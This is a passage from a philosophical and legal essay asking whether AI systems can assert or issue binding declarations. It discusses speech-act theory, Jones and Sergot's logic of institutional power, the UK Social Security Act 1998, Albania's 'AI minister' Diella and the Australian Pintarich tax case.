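Tiehen's premise about causes is harder to defend, and he acknowledges that researchers dispute it. Pearl's argument applies to a learner that only observes. Many current systems also act. They run a program, change a line when it fails and run it again, and developers train them on the results. This gives them evidence from interventions, which the Murcia records lack.

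*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) discusses a broader objection, that LLMs have no intentions of any kind. One of its defenders, Gubelmann, bases it on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch has a purpose only because a watchmaker gave it one, whereas even a single-celled organism maintains itself and so has a goal of its own. Speaking is an action, and an action must serve one of the agent's own goals. Gubelmann grants that LLMs are less rigid than watches, since they organise themselves during training and adapt quickly to new tasks, but argues that their goals still come from outside.

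Gubelmann's test for intention is whether we can distinguish a system's malfunctions from its deliberate wrongs. A police officer may misread a number plate or knowingly write down the wrong number. On this view, a robot officer that fines the wrong driver has simply malfunctioned. The test may well help us decide whom to blame, but it does not settle whether the driver has been fined. If a human officer fines an innocent driver out of spite, the fine stands until someone overturns it, just as it would after an honest mistake.

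Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have these intentions. A machine-written certificate would then be a string of marks that people mistake for sentences. Tiehen, by contrast, grants that "It is raining" keeps its conventional meaning when an LLM produces it. In any case, institutions can give effect to signals that have no literal meaning. At Wimbledon, for example, the line-calling system's silence counts as a ruling that the ball was in.

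Sceptics in legal theory claim that AI only simulates legal acts. A model can draft a judgment in flawless legal language, and the draft may influence a judge, but a judgment takes effect through institutional authority, a set procedure and shared acceptance. AI systems lack these, so people who mistake fluent drafts for binding ones will misjudge their own legal position.

This explains why a judgment written by a chatbot binds nobody today. It is a less convincing reason to think that no AI system could ever issue a binding one, because nobody has institutional authority by nature. A registrar has none until she is appointed, and her office depends on the public accepting it. The argument shows that an AI system would need to be appointed, but a sceptic needs a further reason to think that appointing one could not work.

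*Empty Commitments* (2026) applies to AI agents the old rule that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot keep it. An agent's abilities depend on how its operator has set it up. An assistant that keeps no record between conversations can write "I'll remind you on Friday", but it will have no trace of the promise by then.

Theorists of software agents have long distinguished what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. Many official acts commit only others. A clerk who issues a building permit binds the council without personally promising anything. A machine that could not keep a promise of its own might therefore still issue a permit, if the council's rules made its output binding.

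### Sanctions, toddlers and looser concepts

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, they are supposed to be true or informative), and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the descriptive requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be likely continuations of a text. Models trained further to be correct, or to keep to their sources, may meet it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that these models still cannot assert anything because nobody can sanction them.

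Butlin and Viebahn add the requirement about sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice with norms, in which speakers who say false or unfounded things lose credibility. Williams and Bayne explain that the requirement is met only if other people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and some chatbots may be sensitive to it, since human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. A chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it.

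They defend this last condition with the example of an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough complaints the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its poor reputation causes it to change, but it seems odd to say that anyone has sanctioned it or that it asserts anything.

Sanctions also matter to official acts, but in a different way. When DigiNotar's systems signed fraudulent certificates, browser makers punished the company by removing it from their lists of trusted certificate issuers, and it made no difference whether its servers could care. The validity of each act doesn't depend on the issuer having something to lose either. A judge who no longer cares what anyone thinks of her can still convict a defendant on her last day in office. An institution may have good reasons to design an office so that somebody is answerable for its decisions,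 but those reasons don't show that an act must be invalid if its issuer can't be sanctioned.

Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions, because chatbots have the function of informing people, switch between stating, asking and pretending, and can defend or withdraw what they have said. But chatbots have at best a partial grasp of many words, and the tests available in 2024 suggested that their understanding of other minds was brittle. They conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have some features of assertion, or have them to a limited degree.

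Williams and Bayne compare this to the way children learn to talk. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may not meet all the conditions that philosophers set for adults. Chatbots fall short in other ways, and Williams and Bayne do not claim that chatbots are just like toddlers.

Some of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from inside the models. In two LLaMA models, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that the models have states somewhat like beliefs. The recalibrating thermometer has no similar states and cannot explain its readings or switch to asking questions, so Williams and Bayne need not count it as a proto-asserter.

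Green and Michel, two philosophers whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that speech acts come in degrees. They regard asserting, promising, appointing and betting as all-or-nothing. Williams and Bayne have a reasonable answer for assertion, since little depends on whether "zoo!" fully qualifies as one. The answer works less well for appointments and other declarations. A registry has to either record a couple as married or leave them out. A marriage can be open to annulment, as it sometimes is under Dutch law, but it exists in full until a court annuls it. Even if AI systems are halfway to being speakers, institutions still have to decide whether the systems' outputs count as declarations.

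Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning and that users only make believe they do. Williams and Bayne compare this to children treating a cardboard box as a fire engine, and object that Mallory's view puts chatbots too close to calculators. The view also has an odd consequence for certificates. A make-believe lift certificate would not allow anyone to run a lift. But if the safety inspectorate began to accept such certificates and act on them, owners could run their lifts legally, and it would be hard to see how the certificates' effect was still make-believe.

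In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect that the difficulty lies in existing theories of assertion. They predict that philosophers who ask whether machines can follow the norms of assertion will find current accounts "parochial", because these were built around human beings. Philosophers could then remove what is peculiar to humans and develop a notion of assertion that fits machines. Cappelen and Dever leave this work to others, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category. Williams and Bayne are pessimistic about the project, since someone would have to produce the revised theory and show that it was better than existing ones.

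Cappelen and Dever's own example shows why an AI system's declaration may take effect even if philosophers haven't settled whether the system can assert anything. Lucie, a fictional applicant, asks her bank for a mortgage. An AI system called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is very poor, and another part of the system turns her down with no person directly involved. Her application has failed whether or not SmartCredit has asserted that she is a high risk, because the bank treats the system's output as a refusal.

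### Acts that work by convention

According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that language systems can usefully make statements and sometimes requests, but consider promises, expressions of feeling and declarations inappropriate because the systems have no body or psychology. This is a view about what machines ought to do. Someone could hold it, and want a law against machine-issued declarations, while believing that such declarations would take effect if the law allowed them.

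Declarations may be easier to make without a mind than other speech acts. In 1979, Kent Bach and R. M. Harnish distinguished communicative acts from conventional ones, developing an approach that Sbisà traces back to Strawson. A communicative act succeeds when the audience recognises the speaker's intention. A dinner guest who remarks that it is getting late has asked to go home only if she means it that way, and the request succeeds only if her companion realises this. A conventional act succeeds when an utterance satisfies a convention.

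Bach and Harnish define a convention much as Searle defines a constitutive rule. Doing A in situation C is a convention for doing D in a group if the members mutually believe that whoever among them does A in C is doing D, and if A counts as D only because they believe this. The second condition excludes acts like putting on a coat, which everyone recognises as a way to get warm but which would work whatever people believed. A veto meets the condition, since it stops a bill only because people accept that it does.

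Their conventional acts include those that change the status of a person or thing, such as vetoing a bill or resigning from a job, and official findings, such as calling a runner out or assessing a house for tax. A registrar's declaration that a couple are married is also conventional. They are married even if he is thinking about lunch as he speaks, or privately believes that they will be miserable. He does not have to intend them to form any belief by recognising his intention.

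This greatly weakens Tiehen's argument about declarations. He applies the argument to them by assuming that every type of speech act depends on intentions about other people's minds, and he admits that those who reject this assumption can avoid his conclusion. If Bach and Harnish are right, a registrar with no theory of mind could marry couples by saying the right words on the right occasion.

Bach and Harnish still assume that people who perform conventional acts normally intend their words to count as those acts. Some institutions ignore this intention. A bid in bridge stands whatever the player intended. A jury foreman who accidentally leaves out "not", and doesn't correct himself, can convict someone he meant to acquit. If an employee says "I quit" as a joke, the boss may accept the resignation. More often, institutions presume the intention and may treat the act as void if somebody proves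 that the intention was missing.

Gubelmann's objection therefore has more force here than Tiehen's. If AI systems have no intentions at all, they lack even the simple intention to certify or permit something, and an institution that requires that intention of its officials would have to change its rules before a machine could replace them. Some courts have required a mind. In the Pintarich tax case of 2018, for example, an Australian court held that a decision requires a mental process. But the example of bridge shows that an institution can do without such a requirement.

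Bach and Harnish list certifying as both a communicative and a conventional act. An inspector who certifies a lift tells people that she believes it is safe, which is communicative, and gives it an official status, which is conventional. An AI system might be able to confer the status without telling anyone what it believes. The lift would be just as legal, but passengers would have no inspector's word to rely on and would need some other reason for confidence, such as the system's record in tests.

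The distinction also helps with a problem that Cousens raises about office email in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*. People can no longer be sure that a human wrote a message that makes a promise, gives an order or offers a job, so they may wonder whether anyone has really done any of these things. A company could adopt a rule that letters from its hiring system count as formal job offers, and an applicant could then accept one without asking who wrote it. But if a program writes and sends a manager's personal promise to support an employee's promotion without the manager's knowledge, she has not promised anything, although the company may have to deal with the employee's disappointment.

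Sbisà's reading of Austin makes the division less sharp. She takes him to hold that speech acts of all kinds "take effect" in a way that differs from ordinary causation. Asserting and promising would then also change people's standing with one another, which might extend the argument from convention to assertions by machines. Austin also required uptake, meaning that the audience must grasp what the speaker is doing, but this requirement concerns the audience's mind and doesn't settle what the speaker's mind must be like.

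### The intention behind the procedure

A sceptic can reply that even a distracted registrar means to conduct the ceremony. The encyclopedia article *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone who says in his sleep, "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower". He has promised nothing, and a registrar who mutters the marriage formula in his sleep presumably marries nobody. Williams and Bayne mention ants that happen to trace a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. If ants traced "approved" on a planning application, the applicant would not have permission to build. The sceptic concludes that a declaration needs a human intention somewhere behind it, and that without one, a machine's output has no more authority than the ants' tracks.

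This is plausible, but the intention can be very general. Lottery organisers decide that whoever holds the number drawn from the drum will win. Nobody intends that particular person to win, and the drum has no intentions, but the winner is still entitled to the prize because the organisers meant the draw to settle the matter. Similarly, the people who run Let's Encrypt intend its server to sign a certificate whenever an applicant passes the test, and nobody has to form an intention about each website.

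The reply therefore gives up an important part of the original argument, which required whoever or whatever issues the declaration to have the necessary mental capacities. If the intentions of the people who set up a procedure are enough, the issuer does not need intentions of its own, and nobody needs to have considered the particular case. The sceptic can still say that the act belongs to the organisers and that the machine is only their instrument or proxy. But that is a claim about whose declaration it is, and it gives the lottery winner, or anyone with a machine-issued permit, no reason to doubt that the declaration took effect.

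A general intention covers only what people had in mind when they set up the procedure. DigiNotar meant its systems to sign certificates for customers with approved requests, not for an intruder. The organisers of a lottery know in advance every number the drum can produce, but a language model can write almost anything. If a benefits office uses a model to answer claims, and the model awards a payment that no rule provides for, it is doubtful whether anybody intended that output to count as a decision. The office can reduce the doubt by limiting the model to a fixed list of outcomes, or by stating in advance which of the model's messages are decisions and which are only information.

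## Who holds the power when a machine issues the act?

If the people who set up a procedure supply the intention behind it, the procedure can produce a valid certificate without anybody looking at the case. This doesn't settle whose certificate it is, which affects who can withdraw it, whose limits apply to it, and whether the machine could keep issuing certificates if nobody were in charge of it.

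The three main answers treat the machine as a tool, a proxy or an office-holder. On the tool account, an authority decides in advance that any output of a certain kind will have a certain status. The output triggers that rule, and the authority is still the one issuing the act. On the proxy account, what the machine does counts as its principal's act, as a spokesperson's announcement counts as the company's. On the office account, the machine holds an office, as a registrar does, and the act is its own.

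### A logic of institutional power

In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot developed a notation that makes these accounts easier to compare. They started from the ordinary fact that particular people in organisations, usually in particular roles, can create particular states of affairs by performing specified acts. For example, an auctioneer can sell a painting by bringing down the hammer, but a bystander who does the same can't.

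Jones and Sergot write E_x A for "x brings it about that A", where x is an agent and A is a state of affairs. The arrow ⇒_s means "counts as, in institution s". It resembles Searle's constitutive rule, but it also identifies who acts. A rule that confers power has this form:

E_x A ⇒_s E_y F

In institution s, x's bringing about A counts as y's bringing about F. Often x and y are the same, as when a registrar pronounces the formula (A) and this counts as the registrar's making the couple married (F). They can also differ, as when an authorised employee (x) signs a contract and this counts as the company's (y's) entering into it.

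A further symbol, D_s, marks what holds according to the institution. With it, the reasoning from an act to its official result takes four steps:

1. E_x A ⇒_s E_y F. This is the institution's rule.
2. E_x A. In fact, x has brought about A.
3. D_s E_y F. According to the institution, y has brought about F.
4. D_s F. According to the institution, F is the case, because nobody can bring about something that is not so.

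The conclusion holds only for institution s. A couple who wed in a church that the state does not recognise are married according to the church but single according to the civil register. The inference also cannot be reversed, since a couple can be married without this registrar having married them.

Now let c be a computer and p the public body that uses it. The proxy account needs the rule E_c A ⇒_s E_p F, and the office account needs E_c A ⇒_s E_c F. On the tool account, the computer is not an agent, so E_c cannot appear in the rule. The rule is then A ⇒_s E_p F, where A describes an event, such as a letter headed "award" leaving the system.

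Sergot later applied the idea of institutional power to software. Artikis and Sergot consider systems in which programs built by competing parties interact and nobody can inspect a program's internal state. They treat institutional power as one of the relations that designers must specify, alongside permission and obligation. A rule about what a program's messages count as can apply without any information about what happens inside the program.

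### A computer for which an officer is responsible

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* covers decisions, determinations, assessments and certificates that fall to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, under a list of laws on benefits, pensions and child support. An officer acting under the minister's authority may make or issue them, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". If an outside contractor could have issued a certificate, a computer for whose operation the contractor is responsible can issue it too.

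Parliament passed the Act long before anyone used a language model to write official letters, but the section sets no requirements for how the computer reaches its answer. It applies to a program that adds up contributions, and its wording could also cover one that reads medical reports.

Suppose the Secretary of State has to issue a certificate to a claimant. Let p be the Secretary of State, o the officer and c the computer. A is the state in which a certificate in proper form has gone out, and F is the state in which the claimant has a valid certificate. The traditional route is the rule E_o A ⇒_s E_p F. Section 2 adds a second route, with a condition attached:

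(o is responsible for the operation of c, and E_c A) ⇒_s E_p F

If a claimant's own laptop produces a perfect copy of the certificate, she has no certificate, even if she was entitled to one, because the Act requires an officer to be responsible for the machine. The department's computer can issue a valid certificate even if the responsible officer has never seen the file, because the Act does not require that officer to consider the case.

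Section 2 is more naturally read as giving the Secretary of State two ways to carry out one function, through an officer or through a computer, than as giving the computer an office. It allows a computer to "make" decisions, but those decisions fall to the Secretary of State, and the computer appears beside an officer who acts under the Secretary of State's authority. The computer has no function of its own, and it loses its power as soon as nobody is responsible for operating it.

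This reading also limits what the computer can do. If it printed a marriage certificate, section 2 would give the document no effect, because marrying people is not a function of the Secretary of State under the listed laws. Section 2 would also give no effect to an award of a benefit that a language model had invented. But a mistaken award of a real benefit falls within the Secretary of State's functions, so it presumably stands until someone corrects it, as a clerk's mistaken award would.

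Section 2 fits both the tool account and the proxy account. On both, the decision is the Secretary of State's, which is what matters to a claimant who wants to know whose decision she has received. The accounts differ on whether the computer does anything that deserves to be called an act.

### Tools, proxies and talking clocks

A traffic light is a simple case for the tool account. The law requires drivers to stop at red, and the lamp shows when the requirement applies. We need not suppose that the lamp gives orders. Many official computers work in much the same way. If the law grants a pension to everyone over a certain age with enough years of contributions, programmers can turn that rule into code. The award letter then applies to one claimant what the authority has already settled for all claimants.

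The tool account fits less well when a model has learned to weigh evidence that no rule lists. A department could declare that whatever the model concludes about a claimant's fitness for work counts as the department's decision. That would settle the conclusion's effect, but nobody in the department would have decided whether a claimant with this medical history can work. The tool account can therefore identify the department as the speaker even if no person made the judgement. The declaration may be enough if the law requires only that the department issue the decision, but it does not meet a requirement that the department also consider each claim.

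The proxy account gives the machine a larger part. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig analysed proxies in his work on how groups act through individuals. A spokesperson's announcement counts as the company's because the people involved have given the spokesperson that status. Another philosopher, Nickel, first proposed in 2013 that machines can speak as proxies. Williams and Bayne recount his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's, and he is responsible for it. Nickel thought that responsibility for a machine's speech similarly lies with people or companies, or else "with nobody at all".

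That last possibility is a problem for the account, because a proxy must have a principal, and it is hard to find one when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question about history. Freiman points out that an algorithm generates the answer with no direct human involvement, whereas somebody chose and recorded the warning to mind the gap. The developer has not adopted the chatbot's particular sentence, and the user has only asked for it.

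Green and Michel's example avoids this difficulty. In it, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. Williams and Bayne object that the solution works only for organisations that have given such a blanket endorsement, and they make the same point about a similar account by Arora. This restriction is serious for a general theory of chatbots, but much less so for official acts, because a rule such as section 2 names the principal. If no rule does so, there is good reason to doubt that the output is an official act.

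Williams and Bayne take their second objection from Butlin and Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. A conduit only reads out another person's script. A representative, who may interpret the principal's position and choose the words, also makes her own assertions about what the principal believes. If chatbots are conduits, the proxy account makes them too much like simple machines, and Arora accepts that his version also classifies "talking clocks and thermometers" as proxies. If chatbots are representatives, they need the understanding and other mental capacities that the account was supposed to make unnecessary.

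The comparison with talking clocks is a problem for a theory of conversation, because a chatbot that can defend and withdraw its answers seems to be more than a clock with a large vocabulary. It is not a problem for a theory of declarations, because even a simple device can deliver a declaration for an institution. A school could announce that an examination ends when the talking clock in the hall says "four o'clock". The school would then have ended the examination through the clock's words, however simple the clock is.

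The other half of the dilemma is also weaker here. A press officer who explains a minister's view can get it wrong, so she needs some grasp of it. The output of the computer in section 2 is the decision itself, not a report of one the Secretary of State has already reached in private, so there is no earlier belief for it to misrepresent.

The drawback of this defence is that if the clock is a proxy, the word "proxy" adds little to "tool". The word is useful only where the system has some latitude and the principal must accept the result. Compare a program that prints a standard building permit once a form is complete with one that negotiates working hours with the applicant and drafts the conditions itself. The second program binds the council to terms that nobody there chose. The permit is still the council's, but it helps to say that the program settled the terms on the council's behalf,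 whether or not the program meant anything by them.

### Albania's "minister"

Albania appeared to adopt the office account in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously a digital assistant on the government's online portal, as the world's first AI minister. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". If Diella awarded contracts in its own name as a minister, it would be a machine holding an office. President Bajram Begaj's decrees show what power Albania actually granted and to whom.

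The decree of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister. In the translation in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, Article 2 also gave him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'". Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) has "Virtual Minister" where Euronews has "Ministry". The difference between an organisation and the person who runs it would matter if the article had created an office, but both versions give the responsibility to Rama. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports that the presidency also said at the time that Article 2 assigned the prime minister a specific function.

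A second decree, on 15 September, named sixteen ministers, and Diella was not among them. The new ministers later swore an oath with a hand on the constitution. The Albanian Government's published cabinet list includes responsibility for Diella in Rama's entry.

Rama kept to this arrangement when he introduced Diella to parliament on 18 September. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he linked Diella's appearance to his own speaking time because the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. He then played a video, procedurally part of his speech, in which an avatar in traditional dress told members in a synthetic voice, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional."

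DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported a month later that there was no evidence Diella had a real decision-making role. It also said that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" cannot be separated from a physical person accountable to citizens.

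Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down Article 2 and a sentence in the second decree, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 a majority rejected the request. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's statement. The judges called the question new and held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

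The court then concluded that it could not review the decrees. The disputed wording had a legal effect on Rama individually but set no general rule. The deputies could not bring a dispute over powers between state bodies, because they were not a party to one and it did not directly harm them. The court also could not review the appointment of a constitutional office-holder, because there was no actual office-holder, whatever terms the decrees used.

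The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the virtual minister, Diella, as an AI program that has no legal capacity, cannot act independently and has no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it. The court regarded Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. It was not a ministry either, because it had no organisational structure, property or independent legal responsibility. According to the headline of Aleksi's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), creating the platform was within the prime minister's competence, and the platform exercises no public functions. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

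The deputies lost partly because the decrees had given Diella so little power. No rule in them has the form E_c A ⇒_s E_c F, which would make Diella an office-holder. The quoted provisions also lack the proxy's rule, E_c A ⇒_s E_p F, since they do not state that any output of Diella's counts as a decision by Rama or anyone else. They make Rama responsible for a system but do not specify the legal effect of its outputs. Section 2 of the 1998 British Act went further by giving legal effect to the certificates a computer issues, though it never calls a computer a minister.

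The Albanian ruling leaves open whether a machine could hold an office. The court was considering decrees that created no such office, and its remark about technological tools leaves room for a legislature to confer a power by statute. Its point about legal capacity doesn't settle the question either, because legal capacity is itself an institutional status, which companies have because the law grants it to them. A company still acts, however, through the people who hold posts in it.

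A legislature that wanted a machine to hold office itself would have to give it a power that did not depend on a responsible officer or a principal. If the department that ran the machine closed, the machine would keep its office until someone removed it. The legislature would also have to define the office-holder, so that it was clear whether a new version of the model would inherit the office or the office would fall vacant. This question hardly arises under section 2, because the power belongs to the Secretary of State throughout, and the department may replace its computer just as it may replace its clerks. I know of no logical objection to the more ambitious rule, but section 2 already achieves most of what an administration could want from it.

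### Power, permission and ability

Jones and Sergot also distinguished institutional power from two things that people easily mistake for it: permission, which is freedom to do something without breaking a rule, and practical ability, which is being in a position to do it. The logician David Makinson had given the example, in 1986, of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed faith unless they promise to bring up their children in its religion. If he marries them without the promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are still married under its rules.

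Let x be the priest, A the completed ceremony and F the marriage. The church's rules contain E_x A ⇒_s E_x F, which gives him the power to marry the couple by performing the ceremony. They also contain O ¬E_x A, where O means "it is obligatory that" and ¬ means "not", so he has a duty not to perform it. If he performs it anyway, the couple is married under the first rule and he has breached the second. These conclusions do not conflict, and neither rule follows from the other.

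Medieval Catholic marriage worked like this on a large scale. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required a public announcement before a wedding, so that anyone who knew of an obstacle could come forward. A couple who skipped the announcement broke the rule but were still married. Until the Counter-Reformation, a couple could even marry validly without a priest or witnesses. Church authorities disliked such marriages but recognised them.

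Permission without power is just as common. An actor may pronounce two colleagues married on stage every night for a year without anyone objecting, but this does not make them married.

English statutes can blur the difference between a power and a permission because "may" can express either. When section 2 provides that a computer "may" issue a certificate, the word mainly serves to give the certificate legal effect. Suppose the department tells its staff to send all awards above a certain amount to a senior officer, and a faulty setting lets the computer issue a larger one. Staff have broken an instruction, but section 2 contains no such limit, so on its wording the award's size does not make it invalid. Parliament could make excessive awards void by writing the limit into the rule that confers the power.

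Power and the practical ability to use it can each exist without the other. A benefits computer with no electricity still has its role under the rule but cannot issue anything. An AI agent with a stolen signing key can produce a file that passes every mathematical test, but the issuer's rules do not give it the power to certify.

Whether a file signed with a stolen key counts depends on the exact wording of the rule. If an institution accepts any file signed with the issuer's key, anyone who holds the key, including a thief, can produce a file that counts. If it accepts only files that the issuer has signed after the required checks, the thief's file does not count, even if it looks genuine. In the DigiNotar affair, browsers in effect applied the looser test, although the rules issuers had agreed to were stricter. Automation makes such a gap more likely because software enforces only the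 conditions it can test, which may be fewer than those in the rule.

### What a delegation credential proves

Developers of AI agents, which book travel, file claims or buy goods for a user, face a related problem. A website that receives an agent's request needs to know whether anyone has authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential for this purpose. It would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let a person log in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar.

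The user issues the credential to a particular agent and signs it cryptographically. It identifies the agent and the user, lists what the agent may do, and can describe the agent's limitations. A service can check the credential to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the necessary permissions. The lack of a principal was a problem for the proxy account of chatbots, and the credential supplies one.

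It most directly establishes permission. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight. A user could paste a card number into the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget. The agent would not be permitted to overspend, but it still could, through error or because an attacker had manipulated it. Under their proposal, the booking service would store the card securely and enforce a spending limit, which would restrict what the agent is able to do as well as what it is permitted to do.

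A credential changes what an agent can do only if a service acts on it. In another of their examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses, and the agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a doctor's abilities and opens all the records, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. A credential that described the agent's limits would let the portal request a human review. But the portal grants the access, and a badly designed one could grant it to an agent with no credential.

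Institutional power requires more than either of these. A valid credential shows that the user has delegated something, but not that the user had the power in question or that the institution allows it to be delegated. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that submits treatment details to an insurer's agent. Credentials would help each agent detect an impostor, but whether the submission counts as the hospital's claim depends on the insurer's rules and its contract with the hospital. Once those rules give effect to submissions from agents with suitable credentials, the credential becomes part of the condition on the left of the arrow, much like the responsible officer in section 2.

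A registrar might issue a credential authorising her AI agent to conduct weddings on Saturdays. Any computer could confirm that the signature was hers, that the agent was the right one and that today was Saturday. But if marriage law did not allow registrars to delegate ceremonies to software, the agent would have no legal power to conduct the wedding, even with her permission.

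## When does the law treat a computer's output as an official decision?

Most statutes that let officials make decisions don't mention computers. If software produces an official's letter, a court may have to work out whether the official has decided anything. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where the dispute was over a sentence that a tax officer sent without knowing it was in the letter.

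### The tax office's letter

Joseph Pintarich did not file his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him an account for about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, which the Commissioner of Taxation may do if, for example, special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, could decide it in a Deputy Commissioner's name.

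The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich explained that a long divorce had tied up his property. He remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February 2015, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to take to his bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office wanted the tax of $821,762.75 in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". The trial judge thought the two accounts could be consistent if "it" meant only the dispute over the tax, though Pintarich might have taken it to mean the whole debt.

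Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it on 8 December, and he never read it. The letter had the Deputy Commissioner's name at the end and stated an agreement to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It said that this "payout figure" included estimated interest up to that date. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got there, and said there were "hundreds of template letters around".

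Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich money, and he paid the full sum on 30 January. The tax office then told him that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it waived only the interest that had built up since January and demanded $344,604.90 within fourteen days. In August it said it had issued the December letter in error. After a further application, it waived part of the interest in May 2016, and Pintarich challenged that decision in court. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it issued the December letter, so it could not use that power again to reach a less generous result.

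### Two tests for a decision

All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter offered to settle the whole debt for the lump sum. Nobody disputed that Celantano had the legal authority to make such an offer. His belief that he could not waive more than $75,000 came from an internal policy, which did not restrict his legal power. The letter was unsigned, but the tax regulations did not require a signature.

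The appeal failed because Celantano had not decided whether to waive the interest. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay the tax, but he had put off the question of interest and nobody else had considered it, so there was no decision behind the letter's statement about interest.

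The majority took their test from a refugee case, *Semunigus*. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in more material later that day. The judge had to decide whether the material had come too late. He said that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The tribunal member had plainly reached a conclusion, so only the outward act was in dispute.

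The majority acknowledged this difference but thought the description fitted decisions in general, though they accepted that it might not fit every issue. In an earlier case, two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court held that the local council had refused one permit by granting the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the agency had acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand its outward act as a decision. Celantano had authority, he was dealing with Pintarich's request, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it unread. Similarly, a judge's order that does not express what the judge intended is still an order, and courts have a separate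 procedure for correcting slips.

Kerr did not think every official-looking paper counts. If a dog catcher issued a tax demand, people could safely ignore it, because it would not have even the appearance of legal effect. But when an authorised official acts on a matter properly before them, the result is at least a "purported decision". Purported decisions may turn out to be invalid, but many have practical effect until a court sets them aside.

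Jones and Sergot's notation shows where the judges differed. Let *o* be the officer, *p* the Deputy Commissioner, A the sending of the letter and F the waiver. The majority's rule is:

(*o* has concluded that the interest should be waived, and E_o A) ⇒_s E_p F

Kerr's rule replaces the condition about the officer's mind with conditions that an outsider can check more easily:

(*o* has authority and is dealing with the request, and E_o A) ⇒_s E_p F

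Under Kerr's rule, the waiver might still be open to challenge. The tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision so legally flawed that the office could treat it as void. Instead, it argued that there had been no decision at all.

Kerr warned that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because software already made many decisions without human thought. But his test, as he applied it, still relied on an authorised person who started the process that produced the letter. If a system receives and answers an application with no official involved, nobody has reached the conclusion that the majority's test requires, and there is no authorised person of the kind Kerr relied on. The safest course is for the legislature to say in advance what the output counts as.

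### Relying on an official letter

The majority conceded that the result might look unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on government letters. They accepted it because cases like this would be rare, an agency that disowned a letter would usually have to produce evidence, and this letter was open to more than one reading.

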